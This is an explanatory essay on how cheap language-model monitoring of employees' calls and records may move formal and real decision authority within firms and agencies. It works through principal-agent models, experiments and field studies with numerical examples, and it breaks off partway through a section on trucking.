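# How Cheap AI Monitoring Shifts Decision Rights Inside Firms and Government Agencies

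## What are decision rights, and what does cheap AI monitoring change?

A decision right is the right to make a particular decision. Laws, contracts and internal rules distribute these rights within every firm and government agency: a loan officer may approve loans up to a limit, a caseworker in a benefits office may grant or refuse a claim, and a plant manager may stop the production line. Economists who study organizations explain why a right sits at one level of the hierarchy rather than another largely by who knows what. Software that can read almost anything an organization records has become very cheap, so the people at the top can find out far more about what their employees, offices and automated systems are doing. They might use this information to take decisions back, or they might delegate more decisions because they can now check the results. Economists disagree about which response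 will prevail.

Suppose a company sells packaging machines through regional managers. A customer asks for 15% off a machine that has a list price of $100,000 and costs the company $80,000 to supply. Company rules let the regional manager grant discounts of up to 10% alone. The head of sales at headquarters must approve anything larger.

Economists call the head of sales the principal, the party on whose behalf someone works, and the manager the agent, the party who does the work. He knows things that she does not, for example that the customer has a rival's quote in hand, or that the customer's old machine broke down last month and the plant cannot wait. This is local knowledge, meaning facts and know-how that the person on the spot holds and that take time and effort to pass upward. He learned these things by visiting the plant when nobody had told him to, which economists call initiative.

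His interests also differ slightly from hers. Suppose the company pays him 2% of revenue. He earns $1,800 if the machine sells at 10% off and $1,700 if it sells at 15% off, so the bigger discount costs him $100. It costs the company $5,000, half its profit on the order. Suppose too that the customer will certainly buy at 15% off but has a probability p of walking away at 10%. If the manager holds at 10%, his expected pay is (1 − p) × $1,800, so he does better by offering 15% once p exceeds about 6%. The company's expected profit from holding at 10% is (1 − p) × $10,000, so it does better with the bigger discount only once p exceeds 50%. Their interests therefore conflict when p is between about 6% and 50%. Congruence is the degree to which one party's preferred option also serves the other.

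The head of sales has formal authority over the request for a 15% discount, meaning she holds the decision right and can overrule the manager. She may not have what Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call real authority, which is effective control over a decision and usually goes to whoever is informed. Suppose twelve regional managers report to her (twelve is her span of control) and together they send her sixty requests a week, each with one line of justification. If she refused some at random she would lose good orders, so she signs nearly all of them. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without the information needed to judge it. In their account, this is sensible for a poorly informed principal as long as the agent's aims are not too far from hers. In practice, then, the manager decides on 15% discounts,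 although no rule lets him.

### Moving the decision or moving the knowledge

To make good decisions, the person with the decision right needs the relevant knowledge. The company can give the right to whoever has the knowledge and bear the cost of that person's differing aims, or it can bring the knowledge to the boss and bear the cost of transferring it. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) is the classic statement of this choice.

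Jensen and Meckling drew the trade-off as two curves. As a decision right moves down the hierarchy from the chief executive's office, the cost of poor information falls because the right gets closer to the people who know the circumstances. The cost of inconsistent objectives, which they also call agency cost, rises at an increasing rate. If I(d) is the first cost at distance d from the top and A(d) the second, the best place for the right is the d that minimizes I(d) + A(d), where one more step down would save as much in information cost as it would add in agency cost. Both costs remain at that point, so even a company that has put every right in its best place will lose some orders through ignorance and some margin through self-interest.

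The best place for a decision right may be high in the organization, because hard-to-transfer knowledge exists at every level, as Jensen and Meckling point out. A machine operator knows the quirks of one machine, and the chief financial officer probably knows best how much the company should borrow.

Transferring knowledge takes more work than sending a message, for two reasons. First, Jensen and Meckling count a transfer as complete only when the recipient understands the matter well enough to act on it, which takes her time and attention. Second, nobody knows beforehand which piece of knowledge will matter. After the company has lost an order, anyone can see that one sentence about the broken machine would have settled the question. To be sure of including that sentence, the manager would have had to pass on everything he knew about every customer, and the head of sales would have had to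 absorb it all, though she would never use most of it.

Jensen and Meckling argue that a company needs to watch its manager because he cannot sell his job. The owner of an independent dealership who gives away $5,000 of margin loses $5,000, and if the habit persists the dealership sells for less, so market prices take the place of a monitor. An employee holds decision rights without the right to sell them and keep the proceeds, so the company has to build a substitute out of performance measures, rewards and punishments. Rules such as the 10% cap are also part of that substitute. Jensen and Meckling call such rules the most primitive form of control, because whoever writes them lacks the local knowledge and so rules out good discounts along with bad ones.

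They also concluded that better information technology could shift decisions toward headquarters or toward local managers, depending on whose knowledge became easier to move. At Mrs. Fields' Cookies, headquarters got such detailed and timely data on its stores that it could direct their operations hour by hour. J.C. Penney, a department store chain, used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who then took over much of the purchasing from the central buyers and could choose stock to suit local tastes.

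### Checking before a decision and checking after it

Monitoring can also happen before or after a decision, and the timing strongly affects who ends up deciding. Investigation comes before a decision, when the principal learns for herself which option is best. Verification comes after it, when she checks what the agent did and how it turned out. The head of sales left the discount to the manager because he knew things she didn't. Cheap investigation gives her that knowledge, so she may start deciding herself. Cheap verification makes it harder for him to give away margin unnoticed, so she may let him decide more.

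The head of sales can use the same summary of a manager's call with a customer for investigation, by reading it before she approves a discount, or for verification, by letting him grant the discount and reading the summary at the end of the month. Jensen and Meckling expected better measurement to favour decentralization because it lowers the agency cost of each step down the hierarchy. The company could raise the discount cap from 10% to 20% and check how its managers use the extra discretion. It is less clear whether closer investigation benefits the organization, since a manager who expects the head of sales to overrule him has less reason to visit the plant.

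Verification is also difficult because results do not always show whether a decision was good. The order book shows that the manager gave a 15% discount and made the sale, but not whether the customer would have paid $90,000. A transcript in which the customer reads out a rival's lower quote is much better evidence of that, but until recently hardly any company could afford to have someone read every transcript.

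### What AI monitoring consists of, and what it costs

AI monitoring in 2026 relies on language models, programs that take in text and produce text. An organization runs them over records it already keeps: phone calls, emails and chat messages, changes to software code, contracts and reports, and activity logs, which automatically record who opened, changed or approved what. For a call, a speech-to-text program first produces a transcript. The model then receives the transcript with instructions from someone at the company, for example to note every discount offered, the customer's stated reason for wanting it, and whether a competitor's price came up. It returns a few lines, which other software collects into a digest. That software also sends the exceptions to a person, perhaps every discount above 10% that the customer had not asked for. The same method works on automated systems, such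 as a program that issues refunds and logs each one.

AI reduces the work of moving a mass of knowledge to find the one useful sentence in it, because a model can go through all of it and pass on only that sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, go further and argue that AI turns know-how that used to stay with the person on the spot into data that headquarters can store and copy. This would undercut Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central authority could gather such knowledge. But AI can do this only with knowledge that leaves a record. A model will not find out about the broken machine if the customer mentions it only while walking the manager back to his car.

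The models that produce the digest can also recommend, for instance, that the manager offer 8%. A person overrides an AI system by rejecting or changing what it recommends or does. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, and the vendor is the company that supplies it.

Suppose a large call centre takes 10,000 calls a day, at six minutes a call. Vendors charge for text by the token, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one. Google assumes 175 tokens per minute of speech in its price list, or about 1,050 for a six-minute call. Allowing 2,000 tokens per call, to leave room for the instructions, brings the day's total to 20 million. OpenAI's rate card for business customers lists GPT-6 Luna, its cheap model, at $0.10 per million tokens of input, and Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported the same price for software developers. Reading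 the day's calls therefore costs $2. If the model writes 200 tokens about each call, the 2 million tokens of output add $1, at $0.50 per million.

Listening to the same calls would take a person 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, which is a day's work for 125 people. A more realistic team of five could cover 400 calls in a day, 4% of the total.

The $3 covers only reading the calls. Transcribing them costs far more, at $270 for the day's calls, based on the $0.0045 a minute listed on OpenAI's *Pricing* page. An agency monitoring emails or case files skips this step. Using OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, would raise the $3 to $300. Even then, the company would pay 57 cents per hour of conversation, including transcription. The larger expense is probably paying people to follow up. If the software flags 2% of the calls and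 someone listens to each of those in full, that takes 20 hours a day and costs $500 at $25 an hour. So human attention stays scarce, and whoever decides which calls the software flags also decides where that attention goes.

These prices are recent. As late as the summer, Luna's predecessor cost twice as much for input, after a price cut that OpenAI announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. In a study for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers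 at MIT, estimated a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

Neither figure applies neatly to monitoring. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and their tests cover mathematics, science and games, so they do not measure how often a model misreads a sales call. They also found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models have been able to summarize a phone call for some years, so the slower rate is likely the better guide. But at $3 a day, reading is already so cheap that a further fall in price would not change many decisions. A company would still notice the cost of transcription and follow-up.

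### Three things that people call centralization

Strictly, centralization means moving authority toward the top of an organization, and decentralization means moving it away from the top. People use the words for changes in who is allowed to decide, who actually decides, and how many layers of management there are. Cheap monitoring can affect each of these without affecting the others.

Formal authority determines who may decide. If the packaging company lowers the cap on managers' discounts from 10% to 5%, it has centralized, and anyone can confirm this in the rule book. This authority is often divided. Jensen and Meckling note that in large organizations one person rarely holds all the rights over a major decision, and that some people have the right to propose and carry it out while others have the right to approve and monitor it. The company could let managers propose any discount and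 transfer only the right to approve it to someone else.

Real authority can move while the written rules stay the same. Suppose the cap remains at 10%, but the head of sales now sees a digest of the customer's calls with each larger request, and she turns down a third of the requests she used to sign. The manager has lost control over large discounts, and no document records the change. If she instead begins to sign whatever the software recommends, she has lost real authority too, and it is not obvious who has it now.

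Layers are the easiest of the three to count, because personnel records list who reports to whom, but the loss of a layer doesn't show where its authority went. Suppose the company decides that software can compile the regional managers' reports and removes their jobs, so that all ninety salespeople report straight to the head of sales. The company can move the managers' right to grant discounts of up to 10% up to her or down to the salespeople, and the organization chart looks the same in both cases. Her span of control has gone from twelve to ninety, and Aghion and Tirole's analysis implies that a span that wide leaves her less able to look into any one request, which shifts real authority down to the salespeople even if she keeps every formal right. Cheap monitoring works against that shift by cutting the time each request takes her. Which effect is larger depends on how much of her attention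 a flagged request still needs.

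## Does a boss who can see more decide more, and is the organization better for it?

A digest of every customer's calls lets the head of sales make more decisions, and better informed ones, but it also gives the regional manager less reason to look for good deals. The company gains or loses depending on which effect is larger, and Aghion and Tirole provide a model for working that out.

### The model

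A principal and an agent can carry out one project or none. They have at least three projects to choose from, which all look alike until somebody investigates. For the packaging company, the projects would be the deals it could offer a customer, such as a discount, a lease, free installation or longer payment terms. The principal's best project earns her a profit of B. The agent's best project gives him a private benefit of b, such as an easier job or better career prospects. If they do nothing, both get zero.

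Two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β, measure congruence. The principal expects αB if the agent's favourite project goes ahead, and the agent expects βb if the principal's favourite goes ahead. In the simplest case, there are only two worthwhile projects, and each party's favourite is worth nothing to the other unless they favour the same one. Then α and β both equal the probability that they do.

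The agent and the principal each choose how much effort to spend learning what every project is worth. The agent succeeds with probability e, at a cost g(e), and the principal with probability E, at a cost G(E). So e measures the agent's initiative and E measures how much the principal investigates. Each learns everything or nothing, and each extra bit of probability costs more than the last. They search at the same time, and then whoever lacks formal authority reports to the one who holds it, who chooses a project.

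At least one project would do real harm, so nobody chooses one without information. An uninformed principal can reject the agent's proposal and get zero, or accept it and get αB on average, so she rubber-stamps it whenever α is above zero.

If the principal holds formal authority, the two payoffs are:

Principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − G(E)

Agent: E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − g(e)

With probability E she knows the best project and carries it out, whatever the agent has proposed. Otherwise she signs his proposal, if he has one, and he gets his favourite. She investigates up to the point where a little more certainty costs as much as it is worth to her, and he searches on the same principle:

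(1 − αe)B = G′(E)

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

G′ and g′ are the marginal costs to the principal and the agent of raising their probabilities of becoming informed. The principal gets B if she is informed and αeB on average if she is not, because the agent may propose a project that suits her. She therefore investigates less when he investigates more and when his preferences are more likely to match hers. The agent's information is worth b to him only if she has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. He therefore investigates less as she investigates more, and not at all if she is certain to find out.

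Now suppose she hands him formal authority, so that nobody can overrule him:

Principal: e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B − G(E)

Agent: e·b + (1 − e)·E·βb − g(e)

The conditions become (1 − e)B = G′(E) and (1 − βE)b = g′(e). Her information now matters only when he has none, so she investigates less. He always gets his way when he has information, so he searches more, but she gets this extra initiative only by giving up the choice.

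The result depends on the principal not knowing beforehand which option is wrong. Aghion and Tirole accept that closer checking improves behavior when both sides know what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. Their starting model also gives the agent a fixed wage. When they add a bonus tied to the principal's profit, the agent's real authority grows because he finds more projects and the principal has less reason to look into them.

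### What happens as looking gets cheaper

When the principal's cost of investigation falls, she gains control and the agent loses some initiative. Aghion and Tirole leave open which effect matters more in general. As an example, let B = b = 1 and α = β = 0.8, so each party's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the other. Let the agent's cost be e²/2 and the principal's be cE²/2, where c sets how costly it is for her to investigate. Complete certainty (E = 1) then costs her c/2, which at c = 2 equals the value of her best project.

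| Cost of investigation, c | She keeps authority: E, e | Her payoff | She delegates: E, e | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.69 | 0, 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0, 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1, 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1, 0.2 | 0.96 |

When c = 1.2 and the boss holds authority, her effort E satisfies 1 − 0.8e = 1.2E and her subordinate's effort e satisfies 1 − E = e, so E = e = 0.5. She gets 0.5 from the cases in which she knows and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 from those in which she approves his proposal. Subtracting 0.15 for her effort leaves 0.55.

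When the cost of investigation, c, falls from 2 to 1.2, the payoff of a principal who keeps authority falls from 0.69 to 0.55. She would get 0.80 if investigation cost so much that she never tried it. Her payoff is lowest, at about 0.49, near c = 1, because the agent makes almost no effort and replacing it with her own investigation is still costly. Below that point the agent makes no effort, so there is no more initiative to lose and each further fall in c raises her payoff.

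The boss does better to delegate when c is above 0.8 and to keep authority when it is below. Below 0.8, delegation stops working because she can no longer keep herself from searching. If the subordinate searches even slightly less, it becomes worthwhile for her to search, and he then leaves more of the searching to her, until she always knows and he seldom does. An equilibrium in which he always searches and she never does still exists in theory, but any slip destroys it. Below 0.8, keeping the decision is worth 0.04 more to her than delegating it.

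This crossover is worse for the principal than the phrase "cheap monitoring favours centralization" suggests. As c falls below 0.8, her payoff drops from 0.80 to 0.60, and it returns to 0.80 only at c = 0.4, when complete certainty costs a fifth of what the best project is worth. Between those two values of c, centralizing is her best choice, but she would have been better off without the cheaper technology. The agent does better at c = 0.5, where he makes no effort and gets 0.80 because her choice suits him fairly well. He got 0.50 when he held authority and did all the searching.

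The figures depend on these parameters and on costs that rise with the square of effort. Aghion and Tirole assume that the last step to certainty is prohibitively costly, which would keep the agent from giving up entirely. The results depend most on congruence. With α = β = 0.5, the payoff of a principal who keeps authority dips only from 0.50 to 0.44 before it rises as investigation gets cheaper, and she should take the decision back once c falls below 1. When congruence is below one third, there is no dip, and she should keep authority whatever investigation costs. Cheaper investigation therefore does the most harm when a boss and a subordinate largely agree, because she had the least to gain from interfering and he was doing most of the useful work.

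A principal sometimes knows things without effort, from long experience or from a system that already has the answer. Aghion and Tirole show that she should then keep the right to decide if she is well enough informed. Once E, the chance that she knows the best option, exceeds α (80% in the example), she would rather an independent agent knew nothing, since his knowledge only lets him choose his own favourite over hers. They expected companies to keep the decisions they know best from experience, and to delegate innovative changes more readily than imitative ones.

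### When the boss can only read what the agent has found

All these results assume that the principal can find the best deal herself even if the manager has stopped visiting customers. But much AI monitoring relies on information the manager generates through his work, such as calls that software can summarize only if he makes them.

Aghion and Tirole have a version of the model that fits this case better, in which the principal investigates only after the agent has made a proposal. Because nothing happens unless he proposes something, his effort falls less. With the same numbers as before, his effort is e = 1 − 0.2E, so he searches 80% of the time even when he knows she will check everything and choose for herself.

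But the principal gains nothing from the technology either. If she never looks, he always has a proposal and she gets 0.80. If looking is free, she picks her favourite whenever he has found anything, which is 80% of the time, so she gets 0.80 again. At monitoring costs in between she does slightly worse, with a low of 0.72 at c = 0.2. In this version she makes more of the decisions as monitoring gets cheaper, but her payoff ends up the same. Cheap monitoring helps her make better decisions only if it gives her information that does not depend on the manager's own initiative, such as what customers in the other eleven regions have accepted.

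### Overload as a promise

Most bosses are too busy to investigate much, and Aghion and Tirole argue that this is useful. They give the principal m subordinates, each with his own task, and let her cost depend on the total attention she pays, G(mE). If R is what one subordinate brings in after his fixed cost, the best number of subordinates satisfies

[R − E·G′(mE)] + m·(∂R/∂e)·(de/dm) = 0

Adding a subordinate affects profit in two ways. The first is his revenue minus the cost of the attention he takes, assuming nobody changes how hard they work. The second is the gain from everyone else's extra initiative, because a busier boss interferes less with each of them. At the most profitable team size these effects cancel out, so the last subordinate hired loses the company money when judged alone. Aghion and Tirole call this overload. It is worth having because it assures the others that good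 proposals will go through.

Aghion and Tirole point out that nobody would believe a boss who tried to encourage initiative by promising to leave people alone and play golf. If a large request reaches her when she has a free hour, looking into it is worth her while, whatever she has promised. A boss with too many subordinates doesn't have time to do this, so her promise is easier to believe.

AI that reads everything for her gives her back the hour, which removes the promise. If she divides her attention evenly, the numerical example applies almost unchanged, with the attention parameter c multiplied by the number of people she oversees. Suppose c is one sixth and she has twelve regional managers. Each manager is then in the position shown at c = 2 in the table and yields her 0.69 before his fixed cost. If software cuts c by 40%, to 0.1, each is in the position shown at c = 1.2 and yields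 0.55. Her total falls from 8.3 to 6.6, even though she has better information about each manager.

She could take on more people. With twenty managers instead of twelve, the price of attention times the span is back at 2, each manager yields 0.69 again, and there are more of them. In the model, then, cheap monitoring should widen spans of control until bosses are as overloaded as before, with subordinates no less free. A company can do this only if it has enough work for twenty regional managers or can remove a layer of management in between.

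She could also give up the right in writing, by raising the cap on discounts, or earn a reputation for stepping in only where a bad decision would do serious damage. Aghion and Tirole think the reputation could hold if she is patient and deals with many subordinates, since each one watches how she treated the others. But it takes deliberate restraint, which she didn't need when she was overloaded. Putting the right in writing may not secure it either. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued in 1999 that a subordinate's decision rights inside a firm are only on loan, because those at the top can always take them back. Where that is so, a boss too busy to step in may protect the manager's authority better than a written rule does.

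### Threats that better information undoes

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, reached a similar conclusion about information on the agent's performance. When such information gets cheaper, the principal may find it harder to commit to threats, which weakens the agent's incentives.

Suppose a company replaces any regional manager who misses his sales target. Working hard costs the manager the equivalent of $5,000 a year and lowers his chance of missing the target from 40% to 10%. Losing the job would cost him $30,000, so hard work saves him 30% of that on average, or $9,000, and he works hard. Now suppose the head of sales gets a tool that shows whether a manager who missed his target is able, but not how hard he tried. She doesn't want to lose an able manager over one bad year, so she keeps any manager who is able. If the manager thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she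 will judge him able, he sees only a one-third chance of losing his job if he misses the target. Hard work now saves him $3,000 on average but still costs him $5,000, so he eases off.

The head of sales was right to keep the manager once she knew he was good, so her mistake, if she made one, was finding out. The argument loses its force if the tool also shows effort, because she can then punish him directly for easing off. Monitoring software often records activity, such as calls made and hours logged, more readily than it measures talent, so the threat of punishment may survive in many jobs. It is weakest where good work leaves little trace of the effort behind it. *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard* (Crémer, 2010) later showed that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows. Aghion and Tirole's subordinates likewise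 have less reason to share what they know when they fear that the boss will use it to overrule them.

### Do people behave this way?

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned the model into a laboratory game, played mostly by students in Zurich. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards on a screen. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the others, one was best for the principal and paid her 40, one was best for the agent and paid him 40, and 33 paid nothing. The principal first chose whether to keep the right to pick the card or give it to the agent. Each player then chose, at a rising cost, a search effort between 0 and 100, which was the percentage chance of seeing every card. Participants in the main game played ten rounds with changing partners, and 504 people took part in total, including those in the control experiments.

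In two of the four versions, the principal earned 35 points from the agent's favourite card, so their interests were close, and a principal who wanted to maximize her earnings should always have delegated. Principals delegated only 35.5% of the time in one of these versions and 42.7% in the other, and those who delegated earned 30% and 45% more, respectively, than those who did not. Most principals who kept control did so even though their own forecasts of what the agent would do implied that they would earn more by delegating. In a 50-round version with larger gains from delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds.

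Principals apparently disliked having an agent overrule them, and they were less likely to delegate in the round after it happened. Fehr and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which a principal who had delegated could not search, and so could never see the agent reject her choice. In that version 67% delegated, against 41% in a comparable game where the agent could reject her choice, even though the financial gain from delegating was smaller. The principals who took back the right to decide were those who could see the better card and had to watch someone else pass it over. This is awkward for a firm with cheap monitoring, because a digest of every call lets a head of sales watch that happen every day.

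Having the right to decide raised agents' effort much more than the model predicts, while expecting the boss to investigate closely lowered it much less. In the two versions with close interests, agents without authority chose average efforts of 27 and 17, where the model predicted 35 in both. Many of them chose zero, although a little effort cost almost nothing. Agents with authority chose 59 and 65, where the model predicted 45 and 55. When agents expected ten points less effort from the boss, they raised their own by 1.6 points, where the model predicts 6. If employees resemble these students, a firm that reserves a decision for the top has already lost most of the initiative it is going to lose, and cheaper investigation will reduce it only a little further. Taking back rights that employees now hold would do more damage.

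Bosses may be better at choosing not to look than at giving up the right to decide. In *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes*, an experiment by Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens (2010), the manager always kept formal authority and could only decide whether to pay for monitoring. The worker saw her decision and then chose whether to gather information. Monitoring showed her his findings, if he had any. In theory, she should leave him alone when their interests were identical, because he would bring her the right project anyway, and when their interests were far apart, because monitoring would stop him from searching. In between, she could monitor him and he would still search. The managers' choices followed this pattern, with the most monitoring in the middle. But they had to pay each time they monitored, and the worker could see when they had not. An ordinary boss with AI tools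 may get a daily digest that is already paid for, and the worker cannot tell whether she has read it.

The closest test outside the laboratory comes from a foreign-owned bank in Argentina. Liberti (2003), in *Initiative, Incentives and Soft Information*, studied the division that served large companies, where each client had an account officer who reported to a unit head. In September 2000 the bank made some of these officers Senior Bankers, who took full responsibility for their accounts and no longer reported to a unit head. Their pay scheme stayed the same. Other officers gained part of this freedom because their unit heads now had clients of their own. One unit stayed the same and served as the comparison.

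Liberti had no direct measure of effort, but each year an outside firm asked a sample of the bank's clients to rate their account officer from 1 to 7. About 200 clients answered in 1999 and 180 in 2001. The new Senior Bankers' ratings for time devoted to clients rose by 6 to 8% relative to the comparison unit, and complaints about them fell. The partly freed officers also improved. If people slack when nobody watches them, ratings should have fallen and complaints risen.

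The officers might simply have had more time because they wrote fewer reports for their bosses. Liberti therefore looked at how they priced loans. Senior Bankers relied more on soft information, such as their judgement of a client's management, than officers who still had to convince a superior. A superior can check a balance sheet more easily than a judgement. The bank also sold each client 14 to 16% more of its other services. *Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information*, the later journal version, again finds that officers with more authority put more effort into producing and using soft information.

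The evidence is weaker than the results suggest. The division had only about 25 account officers, and the bank did not choose the Senior Bankers at random. They were nearly three years older on average and had more experience in the bank. They also got bigger offices, so some of the change may come from status. Clients' ratings could reflect long lunches, though Liberti raises this possibility and answers it with the sales figures. The reform also removed supervision and gave officers the decision right at the same time, so it does not show what would happen if officers kept their authority while software began to read everything they wrote.

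A randomized trial at another bank comes closer to that question, because it changed the information available without changing who had authority. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) gave the bank's small-business credit committees a computer-generated credit score for applicants. Managers became less involved in approving loans, the committees got through more work, and lending became more profitable. Committee members worked harder even when they only expected a score to arrive later. Here more information moved decisions away from the managers. The score went to the people who were already deciding, whereas the head of sales in the model has information that lets her decide in the manager's place.

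## When does being able to check work afterwards lead a boss to delegate more?

If a boss can measure how a decision turned out, she can reward the agent for choosing well, and then she has less reason to choose for him.

The packaging company caps its regional manager's discounts because he earns a share of revenue. He would give 15% off once the risk p of losing the order passes about 6%, while the company would wait until it reaches 50%. Suppose instead that the company's accounts show the profit on every order and it pays him a tenth of that profit. He earns $500 if he sells at 15% off and $1,000 at 10%, so he holds at 10% as long as (1 − p) × $1,000 exceeds $500, or until p reaches 50%. That is the same point at which the company would offer the larger discount, and any share of the profit gives the same result. The cap would now block only good discounts, so the company can drop it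 and let him act on what he knows, such as that a customer's machine is broken, without telling the head of sales.

All of this depends on an accurate profit figure. If the manager wins the order by promising free repairs that another department pays for, the accounts credit him with profit that the company never made. Software that reads his calls and contracts could find the promise and charge the repairs to the order. Cheap monitoring can therefore support delegation by letting a company base pay on more kinds of results.

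### What a measured result does to authority

In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows the right choice until someone has searched for it. They contrast this with what economists call monitoring models, in which both sides know in advance what the agent must not do, such as hide income from the tax office. The head of sales is in between, because she cannot tell beforehand which deal is right but can recognize a profitable one afterwards.

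To cover her case, they add a bonus w, which the agent receives whenever the principal earns her full profit B. If u(w) is what the bonus is worth to him, the conditions for her effort and his become:

(1 − αe)(B − w) = G′(E)

(1 − E)(b + αu(w)) = g′(e)

The boss investigates less because she keeps less of the profit, and the subordinate searches more because finding a project can now bring him the bonus as well as his private benefit. Once the bonus is worth at least as much to him as his private benefit (u(w) ≥ b), he always proposes her favourite project instead of his own.

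Take the earlier numerical example at c = 1.2, where the principal keeps formal authority and each party finds the answer half the time. The agent's proposals decide the outcome in 25% of cases. Suppose the principal offers the agent a bonus of a tenth of her profit, and he values it at face value. His chance of finding the answer rises to 77% and hers falls to 29%, so his proposals decide the outcome in 54% of cases. The bonus reduces her real authority but raises her payoff from 0.55 to 0.60, even after she pays it.

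Aghion and Tirole thought this might explain how General Electric ran its businesses in the 1980s, as the business historian Alfred Chandler had described it. Headquarters paid little attention to the old, settled businesses and held them to budgets with bonuses attached. It was closely involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where the products were new and bonuses were hard to design.

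### Acting first, with the chance of reversal

A principal who has no good bonus to offer can let the agent act without approval but keep the power to undo his decisions. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. In their version, the principal's best project may be worth a lot or a little, and stopping a project that has already started costs an amount in between. If she learns that the agent chose badly, she reverses his choice only when the loss is large. The agent has more reason to search for a good project than if he needed her approval, but less than if nobody could overrule him. Aghion and Tirole compare this to a legislature that can take power back from a president only through impeachment.

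Suppose that going back on a signed offer costs the packaging company $8,000 in goodwill. The head of sales will let a manager's offer stand if he gave away $5,000 too much, but reverse it if he promised $30,000 of free modifications. The cost of reversal protects him in the small cases. If software alerts her while the offer is still a draft, stopping it costs almost nothing, so she will stop the $5,000 mistakes too. In practice he then needs her approval again, although the rules still say he doesn't.

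### Why uncertain work comes with freedom and pay for results

In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) found little evidence that companies tie pay less closely to results when results depend heavily on luck. Economists had long expected them to, because workers want higher wages for bearing the risk. Of eleven studies of executives, three supported this prediction, three found the opposite and five found no relationship. In all three studies of sharecropping, farmers kept a larger share of the harvest where returns were riskier.

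He explained the pattern with a construction company that works in Canada and Armenia. Headquarters knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions there, watches what the project manager does and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the project manager there decide and, because he makes the decisions, ties his pay to the project's profit.

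In the simplest version of Prendergast's model, an agent can work on one of two tasks. Their values vary independently with standard deviation σ, and he knows both values while the principal knows neither. If she pays him for effort alone, he does the task he happens to enjoy, and she gets an average one. If she pays him for output, he does the more valuable one, which is worth σ/√π more on average, or about 0.56σ. Let it cost her m<sub>y</sub> to measure output and m<sub>e</sub> to observe effort, and let b be the small extra benefit he gets from the task he enjoys. She should then delegate and pay for output when

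σ/√π > (m<sub>y</sub> − m<sub>e</sub>) + b/2

The last term is there because an agent who works for results will give up his favourite task half the time. If measuring output costs $4,000, observing effort costs $1,000 and b is $200, the boss should delegate when σ is above about $5,500. With three tasks to choose from, the best is worth about 0.85σ more than average, so she should delegate more readily when a job is complex.

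Prendergast's basic model assumes that effort is cheaper to observe than output, so the effect of cheap monitoring depends on how it changes the gap between the two costs. If AI makes only effort free to observe, the boss can watch people work but can't tell from that which task was worth doing. The threshold for delegating then rises from $5,500 to about $7,300, and some people who now choose their own work will get instructions instead. If AI makes both free to observe, the gap disappears and the threshold falls to about $180, so the boss should delegate nearly everything.

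Third, the software might tell her what each task is worth. That would reduce her own uncertainty, which is the σ that matters, so Armenia would become more like Canada and she could go back to giving orders.

Prendergast's evidence from franchising supports the part about effort. A restaurant or hotel chain can hire a salaried manager to run an outlet, or franchise it to someone whose income comes from its profits. In all eight studies he lists, chains were more likely to franchise outlets that were expensive for headquarters to monitor directly, for example because they were far away or had no sister outlet nearby. By the same logic, chains should take more outlets back under salaried managers if direct monitoring becomes cheaper.

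Prendergast notes that his finding reverses if results become much easier to manipulate as work becomes more uncertain. In that case, pay should depend less on results in uncertain work. For example, a surgeon whose pay depends on survival rates can turn away the riskiest patients, and colleagues will notice this more easily with appendectomies than with experimental surgery. This reversal fits General Electric's close supervision of its newest products better than the Armenian example does. A later test, *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority*, found that workers in riskier settings did have more authority. It also found that the expected negative link between risk and incentive pay grew stronger after accounting for authority, as Prendergast had predicted.

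### What truck drivers lost when companies could check their driving

American trucking firms began adopting two devices in the late 1980s that suddenly made verification cheap. The trip recorder, which cost about $500 in 1992, worked like an aircraft's black box. It logged speed, hard braking, idling and the time spent at each stop, and the driver handed over the data at the end of the trip. The electronic vehicle management system cost $3,000 to $4,000. It recorded the same things, but also sent the truck's position to the office and carried short messages both ways. The recorder allowed only verification, while the system also allowed something close to investigation, since dispatchers, who match trucks with loads, could see where a truck was before deciding where to send it next.

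Some truck drivers own their trucks, and others drive company trucks. Under a convention called "no forced dispatch", owners have the right to turn down a load, while a company driver who refuses one can only quit and leave the truck behind. Companies accept these refusals because owners take care of their trucks. A company driver may prefer to drive fast and then take a long break, and nobody could prove it before trucks had recorders.

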